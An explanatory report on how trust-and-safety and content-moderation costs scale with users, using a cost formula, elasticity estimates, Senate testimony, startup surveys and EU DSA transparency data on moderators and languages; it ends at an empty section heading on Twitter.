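# How trust-and-safety costs scale with users, and what that means for AI providers

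## What trust and safety is and what makes up its cost

Trust and safety is the work an online service does to protect its users from harm, fraud and abuse, and to stop people from using the service to harm others. It relies on written policies, software that enforces them and staff who run both. Social networks, marketplaces, dating apps and payment companies do this work, as do AI providers, the companies that run an AI model as a service for the public or for developers. The most familiar part is content moderation, which TSPA's *Trust & Safety Fundamentals*, a curriculum from the field's professional association, describes as reviewing what users post for compliance with a platform's policies. Trust and safety also includes catching fake accounts, refunding victims of fraud and reporting crimes.

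Companies rarely publish what they spend on trust and safety, so it is hard to establish how that spending grows with the number of users. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026), a study of an anti-hate campaign in Nigeria, uses a figure for ordinary moderation spending as a comparison, but that figure had to be built from assumptions. Any estimate has to start with who does each step of the work and what the company pays for.

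### One post and one account

On a large social network, one user might post "I might kill my ex", while another opens an account in the name of a well-known sports shop to take money for goods that do not exist. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, uses the first example to show why moderation is difficult, because the words could be a threat, an exaggeration after a breakup or a reference to a song by SZA.

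Both cases begin with a rule, which policy specialists and lawyers wrote before either user arrived. Facebook's rules had grown from 292 words in 2005 to 18,662 when the Cato Institute counted them. Platforms also write separate, stricter rules for advertisements, groups, events and paid content, so a new feature usually means new drafting. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which makes online platforms publish data on their moderation, also requires companies to set out their policies and tools in their terms, according to the European Parliament's summary. Companies pay salaries for all this work, and the cost is the same whether a rule applies to ten thousand people or ten million.

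Detection comes next, and software does nearly all of it through screening, an automated check on all traffic. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, screens posts and decides the clear cases by software alone, and it screens sign-ups in a similar way. It blocks millions of attempts to create fake accounts every day and catches millions more accounts soon after they open, often within minutes, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. Meta told the UK Parliament that it acted on about 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025, and that its systems found 99.9% of them before any user complained. The company pays engineers once to build such a check and then pays for computing on every item that passes through it.

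The software may well remove the sham shop at this stage. It probably won't remove the post, whose meaning depends on context, so it passes the post on. At Meta, software first routes each item to people with the right language and subject knowledge, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*. It then does the triage, ranking items by severity, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule, so that reviewers see the likely most harmful ones first. This ranking costs little, but keeping reviewers available in every language costs a good deal more.

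Human review means that a person examines the flagged item and decides what to do with it. Employees of outside firms such as Accenture have done much of this work at Meta, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use AI for repetitive reviews and rely less on outside vendors, while people would still play a key role in appeals over disabled accounts and in reports to the police. It also said its newer systems had caught a site similar to the sham shop, which imitated a sporting goods store, by its real logo, very low prices and odd web address. When a person does the review, the company pays for their time. *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, estimates that a content moderator costs £20 to £39 an hour, so a one-minute review would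 cost 33 to 65 pence.

Once a decision is made, the platform can delete the post, show it to fewer people, put a warning screen over it or close the account. Taking the action costs almost nothing, but mistakes add costs. False positives, which are harmless items wrongly treated as violations, are common. Meta's *Precision* defines precision as the share of actioned items that really did break a rule. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put it at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so nearly one action in ten was wrong. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongly removed content at under 0.1%, but that is a share of everything people posted, not just of what Meta acted on. The error rate among actioned items matters more for costs, because the users affected by those errors are the ones with reason to appeal.

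So the author of the post appeals and explains the song. Appeals take up reviewer time, and when reviewers were scarce during the COVID-19 pandemic, some companies lacked the capacity to handle them. Article 20 of the DSA, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and not by automated means alone. A 2024 essay on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog, argues that a great deal of money depends on how "supervision" is interpreted. Labour rises with every complaint if a person must examine each one, but the cost stays much closer to flat if qualified staff may oversee an automated system.

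The last step is a report to the authorities. Staff may pass a credible threat to the police. For child sexual exploitation, the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022) requires a provider that learns of it to report it to the CyberTipline of NCMEC, the US clearing house for such reports. U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures on Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) extended the time that providers must keep the contents of a report to one year. Facebook, Instagram and Threads together sent more than 2.6 million reports in the last quarter of 2025. Ofcom based its cost estimate on a service that employed about one moderator for every 500 reports concerning the UK. Its figures work out at roughly £60 to £180 of labour per report, because the moderators also examine false positives and material with no link to the UK. A company can report more cheaply by leaving that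 work to the recipient. Of the 1.5 million reports involving generative AI that NCMEC received in 2025, 1.1 million came from Amazon AI Services and contained no actionable information.

### The cost formula

These payments fit into one line:

C = F + mG + N·a·(s + f·h) + L

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C | Total trust-and-safety cost in a year |
| F | Fixed cost: writing policies, building and maintaining tools, leadership |
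| m | Number of languages or markets |
| G | Cost of entering each one: local rules, adapted software, recruiting people who know the language |
| N | Number of users |
| a | Activity: items per user per year, such as posts, messages, sign-ups or payments |
| s | Cost of screening one item |
| f | Flag rate: the share of all items that the automated check passes on for closer examination |
| h | Cost of one human review, with an average share of the appeals and reports that follow |
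| L | Losses and compensation: refunds, settlements, fines |

Fixed costs, most clearly F, do not depend on the number of users. N·a·(s + f·h) is a variable cost, so it rises with use. mG falls between the two because it stays the same while a service grows inside its existing markets but jumps when the service enters a new one. A company can also hold mG down by using one set of rules and one workflow everywhere, which is how the industry has achieved much of its economy of scale. Practitioners interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) said that standard policies miss harms that depend on local norms. These policies lower C, but the harm they miss does not appear in any budget. AI may now be lowering G, since Meta expects its newer systems to cover the languages of 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages.

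Most of the cost seems to be variable. In its impact assessment of the Online Safety Bill, the UK government estimated that extra content moderation would cost businesses £1.3 billion to £2.5 billion over ten years, about three quarters of the total. It estimated that risk assessments would cost £17.5 million to £48.7 million.

The flag rate needs a closer look, because it is easy to confuse with prevalence, the share of all content, conversations or transactions that breaks the rules. The flag rate depends on prevalence and also on how good the check is. If p is prevalence, r the share of violations that the check catches and q the share of harmless items that it flags by mistake, then

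f = p·r + (1 − p)·q

Suppose 0.05% of posts on a service break the rules, and the service's check catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.06% of harmless posts. The check then flags about 0.1% of all posts, 0.04% correctly and 0.06% wrongly, so about six in ten reviews go to harmless posts. Harmless posts are so numerous that even a tiny error rate on them can produce more flags than there are posts that break the rules.

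Published prevalence figures can't be used directly in this equation. Meta's *Prevalence* defines the measure as a share of views, so a post that a million people see counts a million times. By that measure, violent and graphic content made up 0.20% to 0.21% of Facebook views in the second quarter of 2026. Views are a sensible gauge of harm, but review costs depend on the number of posts, because a reviewer examines a post once however many people saw it. The cost of measuring prevalence is closer to fixed. Meta has people label a sample of views, which must be larger for rarer violations but hardly needs to grow with the number of users.

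### Cost elasticity

Cost elasticity is the percentage rise in cost for a one per cent rise in users. If it is below 1, cost per user falls as the service grows. At 1, cost per user stays the same, and above 1 it rises. If a service's cost goes from C₁ to C₂ as its users go from N₁ to N₂, the average elasticity is ln(C₂/C₁) divided by ln(N₂/N₁), where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the invented service has $20 million of fixed cost, including market entry, and no losses. Each user posts 1,000 items a year, screening costs 0.01 cents per item, and one item in a thousand is flagged for a review that costs 40 cents. The average item then costs 0.05 cents and the average user costs $0.50 a year, before fixed cost. With fixed cost included, ten million users cost $25 million, or $2.50 each, and a billion users cost $520 million, or $0.52 each. Total cost rises by a factor of 20.8 when the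 number of users rises by a factor of 100, which gives an elasticity of about 0.66.

Elasticity rises from below that average to above it as users increase. As long as variable cost per user is constant, elasticity at any point equals the variable share of total cost, which is 0.2 at ten million users and 0.96 at a billion. Economies of scale are therefore large for a small service, while a very large service's costs grow almost in proportion to its users. Elasticity is 1 when fixed costs are negligible or grow in proportion to users. The Nigerian study assumed proportional growth for simplicity and estimated a moderation budget of about $50,000 a month for the country.

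An elasticity above 1 requires activity per user, prevalence or losses per user to rise as the service grows. At a billion users, a small increase is enough. Suppose the invented service doubles to two billion users while prevalence rises from 0.05% to 0.075%, perhaps because a bigger audience attracts more scammers. The flag rate then rises to 0.12%, the variable cost per user to $0.58, and the total cost to $1.18 billion. The elasticity over that doubling is about 1.18.

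Ofcom's estimates for one tool, hash matching, provide a test that relies on fewer invented figures. Hash matching compares uploaded images with fingerprints of known child abuse images. Building the system costs £17,000 to £339,000 at any size. Yearly running costs are £8,000 to £91,000 for a service with 70,000 UK users and £118,000 to £224,000 for one with 7 million, which implies an elasticity between 0.2 and 0.6. Much of this apparent economy of scale comes from a difference in risk, because Ofcom assumed that the smaller service was a high-risk file-sharing site and the larger one only a medium risk. Ofcom also modelled a high-risk service with 700,000 users, at £33,000 to £150,000 a year. Scaling that service up to 7 million users on Ofcom's own ratios gives roughly £285,000 to £735,000 and an elasticity of 0.7 to 0.9.

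The amount of abuse need not track the number of users at all. The number of fake accounts Facebook acted on fell from 1.4 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to 687 million in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.1 billion by the end of that year, while its user base had no such swings. Meta estimated in a report under the EU's disinformation code that fake accounts made up about 4% of daily users in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. Because attackers decide when to attack, a trend based on two quarters can slope almost any way.

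### Five ways to measure size

Users are only one measure of a service's size, and the choice of measure can change whether safety costs seem to grow faster or slower than the service. If a service's users double over some period while its content triples, its revenue quadruples and its safety costs grow to two and a half times their earlier level, the elasticity of those costs is 1.32 with respect to users, 0.83 with respect to content and 0.66 with respect to revenue. Costs have risen per user but fallen per item of content and per dollar of revenue.

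The volume of content tracks trust-and-safety work most closely, because software screens individual items and people review them. For AI providers, the equivalent measure is the number of tokens. A token is a unit of text, roughly a short word or part of one, and providers use it to measure and price use. Two AI services with the same number of users can process very different numbers of tokens if one answers short questions and the other writes software all day.

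Revenue shows whether a company can afford the work, and some costs depend on it directly. The UK charges providers whose worldwide revenue exceeds a threshold to cover the running costs of its online safety regime (Ofcom, *Online Safety*, 2025). But both revenue and moderation costs are spread unevenly across languages and countries. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimates that avoiding 80% of exposure to hate speech would cost 7.9% of global revenue across eight languages and about 1.3% for English alone.

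Product surface, the set of features through which people can abuse a service, has no natural unit, and the formula has no separate term for it. A new feature instead changes the other terms. Image upload needs its own policy and tools (F), adds items (a), costs more to screen than text (s) and changes the flag rate (f). Payments add losses (L). According to TechStory, OpenAI sent NCMEC 947 child exploitation reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, a 79-fold rise that far exceeds any growth in its users. According to WIRED's article *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, OpenAI reports uploads as well as requests, and ChatGPT lets users upload files, including images. The 2025 count predates Sora, the video app OpenAI released that September.

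## What social media platforms spend and how many people they employ

The best-known figures on platforms' safety budgets date from 31 January 2024, when the chief executives of five social media companies testified to the US Senate Judiciary Committee about the sexual exploitation of children online. *Transcript* (Hendrix, Iyer and Miller, 2024) is a lightly edited record of the hearing. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had around 40,000 people working on safety and security and had invested around $5 billion in that work over the previous year. Shou Chew said TikTok had more than 40,000 trust-and-safety professionals and expected to invest more than $2 billion in 2024. Linda Yaccarino, then head of X, reported 2,300 people, and Evan Spiegel of Snap, which runs Snapchat, reported about 2,000. Jason Citron of Discord, a chat service popular with video game players, said 15% of its 800 or so employees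 worked on trust and safety. That is about 120 people, although he also spoke of "hundreds of people".

These numbers are out of date. Meta and TikTok have since shifted much of their review work to software, and X later reported 1,275 moderators. The testimony is still useful for comparing companies, because five of very different sizes answered similar questions on the same day.

| Company | Safety staff | Monthly users worldwide | Staff per million users | Yearly safety spending | Spending per user |
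|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 40,000 | 4 billion | 10 | $5 billion | $1.25 |
| TikTok | 40,000 | 1 billion | 40 | $2 billion | $2.00 |
| Snap | 2,000 | 800 million | 2.5 | not given | not given |
| X | 2,300 | 500 million | 4.6 | not given | not given |
| Discord | 120 | 150 million | 0.8 | not given | not given |

Chew, Spiegel and Citron gave their companies' user numbers at the hearing. The numbers for Meta and X are rounded from those companies' public claims at about that time.

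TikTok and Snap had similar numbers of users, but TikTok had twenty times the safety staff. Differences between their products may explain much of the gap. TikTok shows people public videos by strangers and checks every upload, whereas Snapchat is built around private messages that disappear by default. Spending wasn't proportional to headcount either. Meta spent about $125,000 per safety worker and TikTok about $50,000, perhaps because Meta's total included more engineering and TikTok's included more review labour in countries with lower wages.

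The two budgets look small as a share of revenue. The Integrity Institute, a group of people who work on platform safety, analyzed the hearing in *Exploring the Depths of Online Safety* (2024). It compared Meta's $5 billion with revenue of $115 billion (4.3%) and TikTok's $2 billion with revenue of $85 billion (2.4%). Meta's 2023 revenue was nearer $135 billion, which lowers its share to 3.7%. The $85 billion appears to be the revenue of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, so TikTok's budget was probably well above 2.4% of its own revenue.

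### Which users, and which staff

Meta prefers to publish its number of daily users, which was about 3.2 billion at the time. It had about 13 safety workers per million daily users. Comparing that with X's ratio for monthly users exaggerates the gap, because a service always has fewer daily users than monthly ones. Per million monthly users, Meta had 10 safety workers and X had 4.6.

The distortion is larger for services that people open less often. Snap reported 469 million daily and 932 million monthly users for the second quarter of 2025, and its stated growth rates imply about 432 million and 868 million a year earlier. Its 2,000 staff come to 4.6 per million daily users or 2.3 per million monthly users on the year-earlier figures. Meta's staffing per user was 2.7 times Snap's by daily users and 4.3 times by monthly users. Daily users are closer to the amount of activity a company has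 to police, while monthly users are closer to the number of accounts someone could abuse.

Headcounts depend even more on who counts as staff. In one of its early DSA reports, Meta described a safety and security team of around 40,000 people, about 15,000 of whom reviewed content, according to Social Media Today's *Does X now have a lot fewer moderators than other apps*. The rest would include engineers, policy staff and others who don't review posts. When Senator Thom Tillis asked at the hearing how many people looked at abusive images around the clock, Zuckerberg blurred this distinction by answering that it was most of the 40,000.

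Meta had twice X's staffing per user on the broader count, but counting only its 15,000 reviewers gives 3.8 per million monthly users, fewer than X's 4.6. X's figure of 2,300 was probably closer to a count of reviewers, since Yaccarino was answering Tillis's question, so the lower Meta figure is the fairer comparison.

### A rough elasticity

Cost elasticity can be read from figures like these by plotting staff against users on logarithmic scales and fitting a straight line. The slope of the line is the elasticity. It comes out quite differently depending on which companies and counts go in:

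| Companies and counts | Elasticity of staff to monthly users |
|---|---|
| Meta, TikTok, X and Snap, as testified | 1.4 |
| Meta, X and Snap, as testified | 1.5 |
| Meta, TikTok, X and Snap, with only Meta's 15,000 reviewers | 0.9 |
| All five companies, as testified | 1.8 |

The testimony's figures, as given, suggest that staffing grows faster than users, but changing one company's definition makes staffing appear to grow more slowly than users. The statistical uncertainty is even larger. For the four companies as testified, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of slopes consistent with the data) runs from about −2.5 to 5.3. Adding Discord narrows the interval to between 0.15 and 3.5, mostly because Discord is so much smaller than the others.

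Only Meta and TikTok gave figures for trust-and-safety spending. Meta had four times as many monthly users and spent two and a half times as much, an elasticity of 0.66. A line always fits two points exactly, so we can't estimate the error in that number from these data. The two companies have about the same trust-and-safety headcount, which gives an elasticity of zero.

Meta's safety spending, however, seems to have grown faster than Facebook's user base. Zuckerberg said the company had invested more than $20 billion in safety since 2016, including the $5 billion from the last year. That leaves about $15 billion for the previous seven years or so, roughly $2 billion a year. Spending in the last year was more than double that average, while Facebook's monthly users grew by about two-thirds over the whole period. Some of the increase could be the company making up for work it had neglected.

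These five observations more or less rule out the idea that safety staffing is mainly a fixed cost, since Discord managed with 120 people while Meta employed 40,000. They are too few to show whether the elasticity of large platforms is 0.8 or 1.3, which matters far more for forecasting a budget. They also compare different companies at one moment, whereas the question is how staffing changes as one company grows. TikTok's high staffing might reflect its size, its type of product, political pressure in Washington or all three, and the data cannot separate these causes.

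Self-reported figures can also be misleading. A company can replace employees with outside contractors, or count teams that spend only a small part of their time on safety, as the Integrity Institute pointed out. It could also launch a dangerous feature and hire moderators to deal with the harm, which would raise its headcount even though its users were less safe.

### Startups and mid-size services

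The effect of size is clearer when the companies compared differ more in size. *Startups, Content Moderation, & Section 230* presents a 2021 survey by Engine, a US advocacy group for startups, of small and mid-size companies that host users' posts. Section 230 is the US law that protects websites from most lawsuits over those posts. The startups had fewer than ten employees, less than $100,000 in yearly revenue and 1,000 to 5,000 monthly users. The mid-size companies had 100 to 5,000 employees, yearly revenue from $50 million to more than $1 billion, and between almost 1 million and just under 500 million monthly users.

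Startups spent between a few dollars and more than $150 per user on moderation. Mid-size companies spent between several cents and a few dollars. Engine attributed the difference to economies of scale, and its list of expenses makes that plausible:

| Expense | Startups | Mid-size companies |
|---|---|---|
| Moderators | No one working on it full time | Mostly $1 million to $5 million a year |
| Training | Up to $10,000 a year | Up to $250,000 a year |
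| Building their own tools | $40,000 to $1 million in total | $500,000 to $30 million in total |
| Maintaining those tools | Up to $50,000 a year | From under $250,000 to $5 million a year |
| Licences for outside tools | Up to $10,000 a year | From under $250,000 to $5 million a year |

Most of the startups used no moderation software. They had too little content to need it, found it too expensive and would still have needed people to check its decisions. One founder said a legal duty to filter content "would put us out of business". A $40,000 tool costs $8 per user on a service with 5,000 users and less than a tenth of a cent per user on one with 50 million.

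Legal fees also vary little with the number of users, since they depend on the case. Engine estimated that getting a case dismissed early costs $15,000 to $80,000, even with Section 230's protection, and that a case that goes to trial costs $100,000 to $500,000 or more. A single lawsuit can therefore use up a startup's entire funding but be a minor expense for a large company.

These ranges give a rough elasticity if "a few dollars" means $3 and the low end for mid-size companies means 5 cents. The middle of each range, on a logarithmic scale, is then about $21 per user for a startup with 2,200 users and about 39 cents for a mid-size company with 22 million, which gives an elasticity of just under 0.6. Pairing the highest startup cost with the lowest mid-size cost gives about 0.1, and pairing the lowest startup cost with the highest mid-size cost gives 1. The interval is wide, but almost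 all of it is below 1, unlike the results from the Senate testimony.

The survey has weaknesses. Engine campaigns to preserve Section 230, and high costs for startups support its case. It also did not publish the number of companies that took part. The survey's cost per user is based on services with very few users, and on a site with 1,000 users, even a few hours a week of a founder's time can produce a high figure. Still, the finding that very small services pay more per user fits the cost formula, because a small service spreads its fixed costs over fewer users.

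Meta's $1.25 and TikTok's $2 per user are within Engine's range for mid-size companies, although Meta has eight times as many users as the largest of them. Cost per user therefore seems to fall mostly as companies grow from a few thousand users to several million, and then to level off or even rise. However, Meta's and TikTok's totals include security and other work that Engine's respondents may have left out.

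### What the EU's transparency reports add

Newer figures come from the DSA, which requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to report on their moderation every six months, including their moderators' qualifications and languages. The reports used to vary so much in format that they were hard to compare. A common template took effect in July 2025, and the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists the first reports to use it in February 2026 and a second round in August.

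TikTok's August report allows the best comparison over time. According to Social Media Today, it lists 3,738 moderators for 189 million EU users, 64 more moderators than in the second half of 2025. That implies 3,674 for that period, which matches press reports from early 2026. Press reports in late 2023 gave 6,125 moderators for TikTok's first DSA report. The company had 135.9 million EU users at that time, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*.

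| TikTok in the EU | Moderators | Monthly users | Moderators per million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | 6,125 | 135.9 million | 45 |
| Second half of 2025 | 3,674 | 178 million | 21 |
| First half of 2026 | 3,738 | 189 million | 20 |

Over the whole period the elasticity of TikTok's moderator count is about −1.5, since users rose by 39% while moderators fell by 39%. Over the last six months it is about 0.3. Neither number measures how review work grows with an audience, because TikTok was replacing reviewers with software during much of this time. Most of a moderator's time must go on work other than removing posts, such as looking at posts that turn out to be harmless, deciding appeals and checking the software. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. The remaining 6.1 million come to only about 13 a day for each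 moderator, assuming 125 working days.

Comparing platforms is harder. Press reports in early 2026 put the number of Meta's EU moderators at 7,704. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports to use the common template and found 262 million monthly users for Facebook and 289 million for Instagram, which share one pool of moderators. Many people use both apps, so the number of distinct users is between 289 million and 551 million. Meta therefore had between 14 and 27 moderators per million EU users, against TikTok's 21. The elasticity of moderator numbers with respect to users, measured between TikTok and Meta, is 0.66 if no one uses both of Meta's apps and 1.5 if every Facebook user is also on Instagram.

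Other companies' counts aren't specific to the EU. X's *DSA Transparency Report* for April to September of either 2024 or 2025 lists 1,275 moderators, who handle cases from the whole world. That is 20 per million of X's 65 million EU users, the same as TikTok, but 2.6 per million of its roughly 500 million users worldwide. YouTube reported 6,024 moderators whose work doesn't depend on language, but didn't explain who they were or which countries they covered.

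The user counts are no more reliable. Trujillo and colleagues compared each platform's users in every EU country with an intentionally high upper limit, the combined number of residents, businesses and foreign tourists. YouTube reported 47 million users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million people, and 479 million across the EU, more than the EU's population. Google, which owns YouTube, blamed the difficulty of recognising one person on several devices, although its figures covered only signed-in users. Social Media Today observed that X's older user totals included visitors who had not logged in.

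The eight largest platforms all report how many times they removed or restricted something on their own initiative for breaking their rules. These counts measure workload better than headcounts do. Pinterest took about 2.2 such actions per EU user in the second half of 2025, TikTok 1.5, Facebook 0.7 and LinkedIn 0.07. A line fitted through all eight platforms on logarithmic scales gives an elasticity of actions to users of about 1.0, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 2.5. Differences in the number of users account for only about a third of the variation in actions.

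The number of moderation actions may be roughly proportional to users, but some actions cost more than others. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) states that software carried out 99% of spam removals in the EU in the first half of 2025 but only 11% of removals for violence and incitement. A platform with little spam and many threats would therefore need far more people than one with mostly spam to make the same number of removals.

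Even the number of actions is uncertain. The DSA also requires platforms to send a record of each decision to a public database, which should match their reports. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook's database entries were within about 7% of its report. YouTube, however, reported about 30 million actions on users' content under its own rules but sent the database only 170,000, and LinkedIn reported 4 million but sent 150,000. It is unclear from the discrepancies which source is more accurate. DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) had already described inconsistent counting at Google, which counted moderators by different methods across its services and listed some under a language called "Unknown".

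### Why each language is a step in cost

The DSA reports are most useful on language, because platforms have to state how many moderators they have for each EU language. X's report lists 1,117 people whose main language is English (88% of the total), 69 for German, 67 for French, 15 for Spanish, 5 for Portuguese, and one each for Italian and Bulgarian. Some know a second language, including 41 who know Spanish and 22 who know Portuguese, but the report lists no one with Dutch or Swedish as a main or second language.

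The number of moderators per language means little without the volume of posts in that language, and *Trading nuance for scale?* points out that the DSA does not require platforms to report the language of the content they moderate. In *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms*, Tonneau and colleagues (2025) estimated the volume from 375 million tweets and a random sample of about 26,000 YouTube videos. A program identified the languages, and the researchers corrected its errors using native speakers' judgements. For moderator numbers, they averaged the counts in six companies' DSA reports between summer 2023 and autumn 2024, treating any EU language missing from a report as having no moderators. This method avoids the mismatch between worldwide staff and EU users because it compares moderators and posts in the same language, wherever they are.

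YouTube, Meta and TikTok had moderators for almost every official EU language. X, LinkedIn and Snapchat had large gaps, especially in southern, eastern and northern Europe. The Media Leader's *Social platforms’ ‘language blind spots’ in content moderation bring brand safety concerns* reports that 16 million EU users of X (14%), 8 million of LinkedIn (16%) and 7 million of Snapchat (7%) had no moderator for their national language. On X, the languages with no moderators made up an average of 31% of tweets in the countries where they are official.

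Among languages that did have moderators, staffing relative to the volume of posts also varied widely. X had 27 moderators for every million English posts a day. Portuguese had 9% of that rate, and Spanish and Arabic had 7%. Italian had about as many moderators as Bulgarian, although people posted 78 times as much in Italian. YouTube had proportionally more moderators for most European languages than for English, but fewer for Spanish and Portuguese. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic together averaged 55% of the English rate on YouTube and 7.5% on X.

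Tonneau and colleagues warned that English is only a baseline and that even 27 moderators per million posts might be too few. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* combined X's 2023 staffing figures with samples of tweets and estimated that moderators could review about 25% of hateful tweets in German and 1% in Spanish. Moderators had almost no effect on how much hate users saw in Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic.

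Staffing is unequal partly because each added language brings a fixed cost. A platform that adds a language must recruit people who speak it, and keeping one seat filled day and night takes 8,760 hours a year, or about five people once holidays and sick leave are included. At the £20 to £39 an hour that Ofcom assumes for a moderator, the seat costs between £175,000 and £340,000 a year. It can handle about 525,000 one-minute reviews, so the cost stays the same until the language produces more than that and the platform needs another seat. These wages are only part of G, the term in the cost formula for entering one more market.

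Screening software adds to this step in cost because it learns from labelled examples, and some languages have very few. CDT (2025), a report by the digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, studied Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua and called them "low resource" languages because too little training data exists to build accurate models for them. A platform that enters such a market has to pay people to produce the data or accept weaker screening, which either misses more violations or sends more harmless posts to the same few reviewers.

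These steps are too expensive for a small service. Staffing one seat in each of the EU's 24 official languages costs between £4.2 million and £8.2 million a year, which is 8 to 16 pence per user for a service with 50 million users and £8 to £16 per user for one with 500,000. A small service will usually do without most of the languages, so its accounts will show low spending.

X has 65 million EU users. Adding a seat in each of the 17 EU languages missing from its list of main languages would take about 85 people, or 7% more moderators than it reported, at £3 million to £5.8 million a year. That is the minimum, and matching its English staffing level in Spanish alone would take about fourteen times as many Spanish moderators as X had.

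Tonneau and colleagues suggested that, besides cost, these choices might reflect pressure from regulators in some countries, the amount of harmful content in each language, and advertising revenue, which is higher in wealthier regions. The gaps in coverage affect any elasticity estimated by comparing platforms. YouTube, Meta and TikTok have paid for moderators in languages that X, LinkedIn and Snapchat have left partly or wholly without them, so some of the extra staff at the larger platforms provide better coverage. Comparing headcounts therefore makes growth look more expensive than it would be for a platform that kept its coverage constant.

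## How human review grows with content and with the quality demanded

To maintain its coverage as it grows, a platform has to review the same share of questionable posts every year. The cost depends on how posts reach reviewers and how many harmful posts the company is willing to miss.

### From flag to decision

Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021), who worked at Facebook at the time, described its review system in *QUEST*. Each user report or software flag created a job, which was a task to review one post. Two users who reported the same post at different times created two jobs, and a report about a whole page could create a job for each of its posts, so the number of jobs could grow faster than the amount of content. Software sorted the jobs into queues by language, market and suspected violation. Reviewers could take jobs only from queues whose language and rules they knew, and they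 cleared each post, acted on it or passed it to someone else.

The order of the queue matters because reviewers rarely reach the end of it. By 2020 Facebook had stopped reviewing reports in the order they arrived, according to its post *How We Review Content* (2020). Meta says reviewers used to spend the vast majority of their time on posts that users had reported, many of them minor or harmless.

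*Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) describes three rules that platforms use to rank posts for human review, which can give quite different orders. Suppose post A is 90% likely to break a rule, drew 100 views in the last hour and is predicted to draw 5,000 more, while post B is 20% likely to break one, drew 1,000 views and is predicted to draw 100 more. Ranking by probability alone puts A first. Ranking by probability times recent views puts B first (200 against 90), and ranking by probability times predicted views puts A first (4,500 against 20).

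Ranking by views can also waste reviews on posts that were about to stop spreading. In an example from Gocmen and colleagues, a text post and a video arrive in every period, and there is time to review only one. The text would do 10 units of harm over its life. Half of the videos do 3 units and then stop, and the other half do 27. A rule based on recent or predicted views always picks the new video and lets through 10 units of harm per period. Waiting one period to see whether the video keeps spreading lets through only 8 on average. Gocmen and colleagues built this idea into a ranking algorithm that saved 11% to 20% of reviewer hours in simulations, which combined real view histories from YouTube with invented probabilities of violation.

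In those simulations reviewers reach between 1% and 20% of the queue, because people post far more than reviewers can check. A post stays online while it waits and leaves the queue once it stops attracting views. A company can therefore set its review spending at almost any level. If content doubles and staff numbers stay the same, reviewers check half as large a share of the queue, but the accounts show only a lower cost per user.

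### How many reviewers a deadline requires

Some queues have deadlines. Facebook set limits on turnaround time, the time between a job's arrival and the decision on it. The minimum number of reviewers is the arrival rate multiplied by the handling time. If 100 posts arrive every hour and each takes three minutes, reviewing them takes five hours of work every hour, so at least five reviewers must be on duty. Five would still miss most deadlines, because posts arrive in bursts and reviewers with no spare time never catch up.

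Makhijani and colleagues built a simulator, QUEST, to let Facebook test staffing plans before adopting them. One plan moved a queue to reviewers in Texas. The move left reviewers' available time at 1,660 hours but raised their work from 1,601 hours to 1,653. Utilisation, the share of available time that reviewers spend on jobs, rose from 96.4% to 99.6%, and average turnaround rose from 189 seconds to 1,343. A 3% increase in work therefore made turnaround about seven times as long. About 54 more reviewer hours would have brought utilisation back to its old level.

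Call centres face a similar problem, and a common rule of thumb there is to start with the minimum number of staff the work requires and add the square root of that number. The table applies the rule to posts that take three minutes each to review.

| Posts per hour | Reviewers strictly required | Reviewers on duty | On duty per 100 posts an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 57 | 5.7 |
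| 10,000 | 500 | 522 | 5.2 |

Large queues need fewer reviewers per post because bursts in one part of the traffic tend to coincide with lulls in another, so a big team needs proportionally less spare capacity. Ten separate queues of 100 posts an hour need about 72 reviewers in total, while one queue of 1,000 needs 57. The saving shrinks as queues grow, with the elasticity of staff with respect to posts rising from about 0.90 between the first two rows to 0.96 between the last two.

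A company can pool only work that the same people can do. Posts in Finnish and Thai need separate queues however large the platform is, which adds to the cost of each language. Pooling also saves nothing when reviewers never clear their queue, because they are never idle. Makhijani and colleagues warned that textbook formulas fit Facebook badly, because its arrival rates changed over time and it didn't always have enough reviewers. The table illustrates why pooling helps, but Facebook used simulation to set its own staffing.

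Ranking jobs can't fully make up for a shortage of reviewers either. For queues with deadlines, Makhijani and colleagues scored each job by adding the probability that it was urgent to a term that grew with its waiting time. Giving more weight to waiting time reduced missed deadlines but delayed the urgent jobs. With a fixed number of reviewers, the company had to choose which of the two to improve.

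### What Twitter left online

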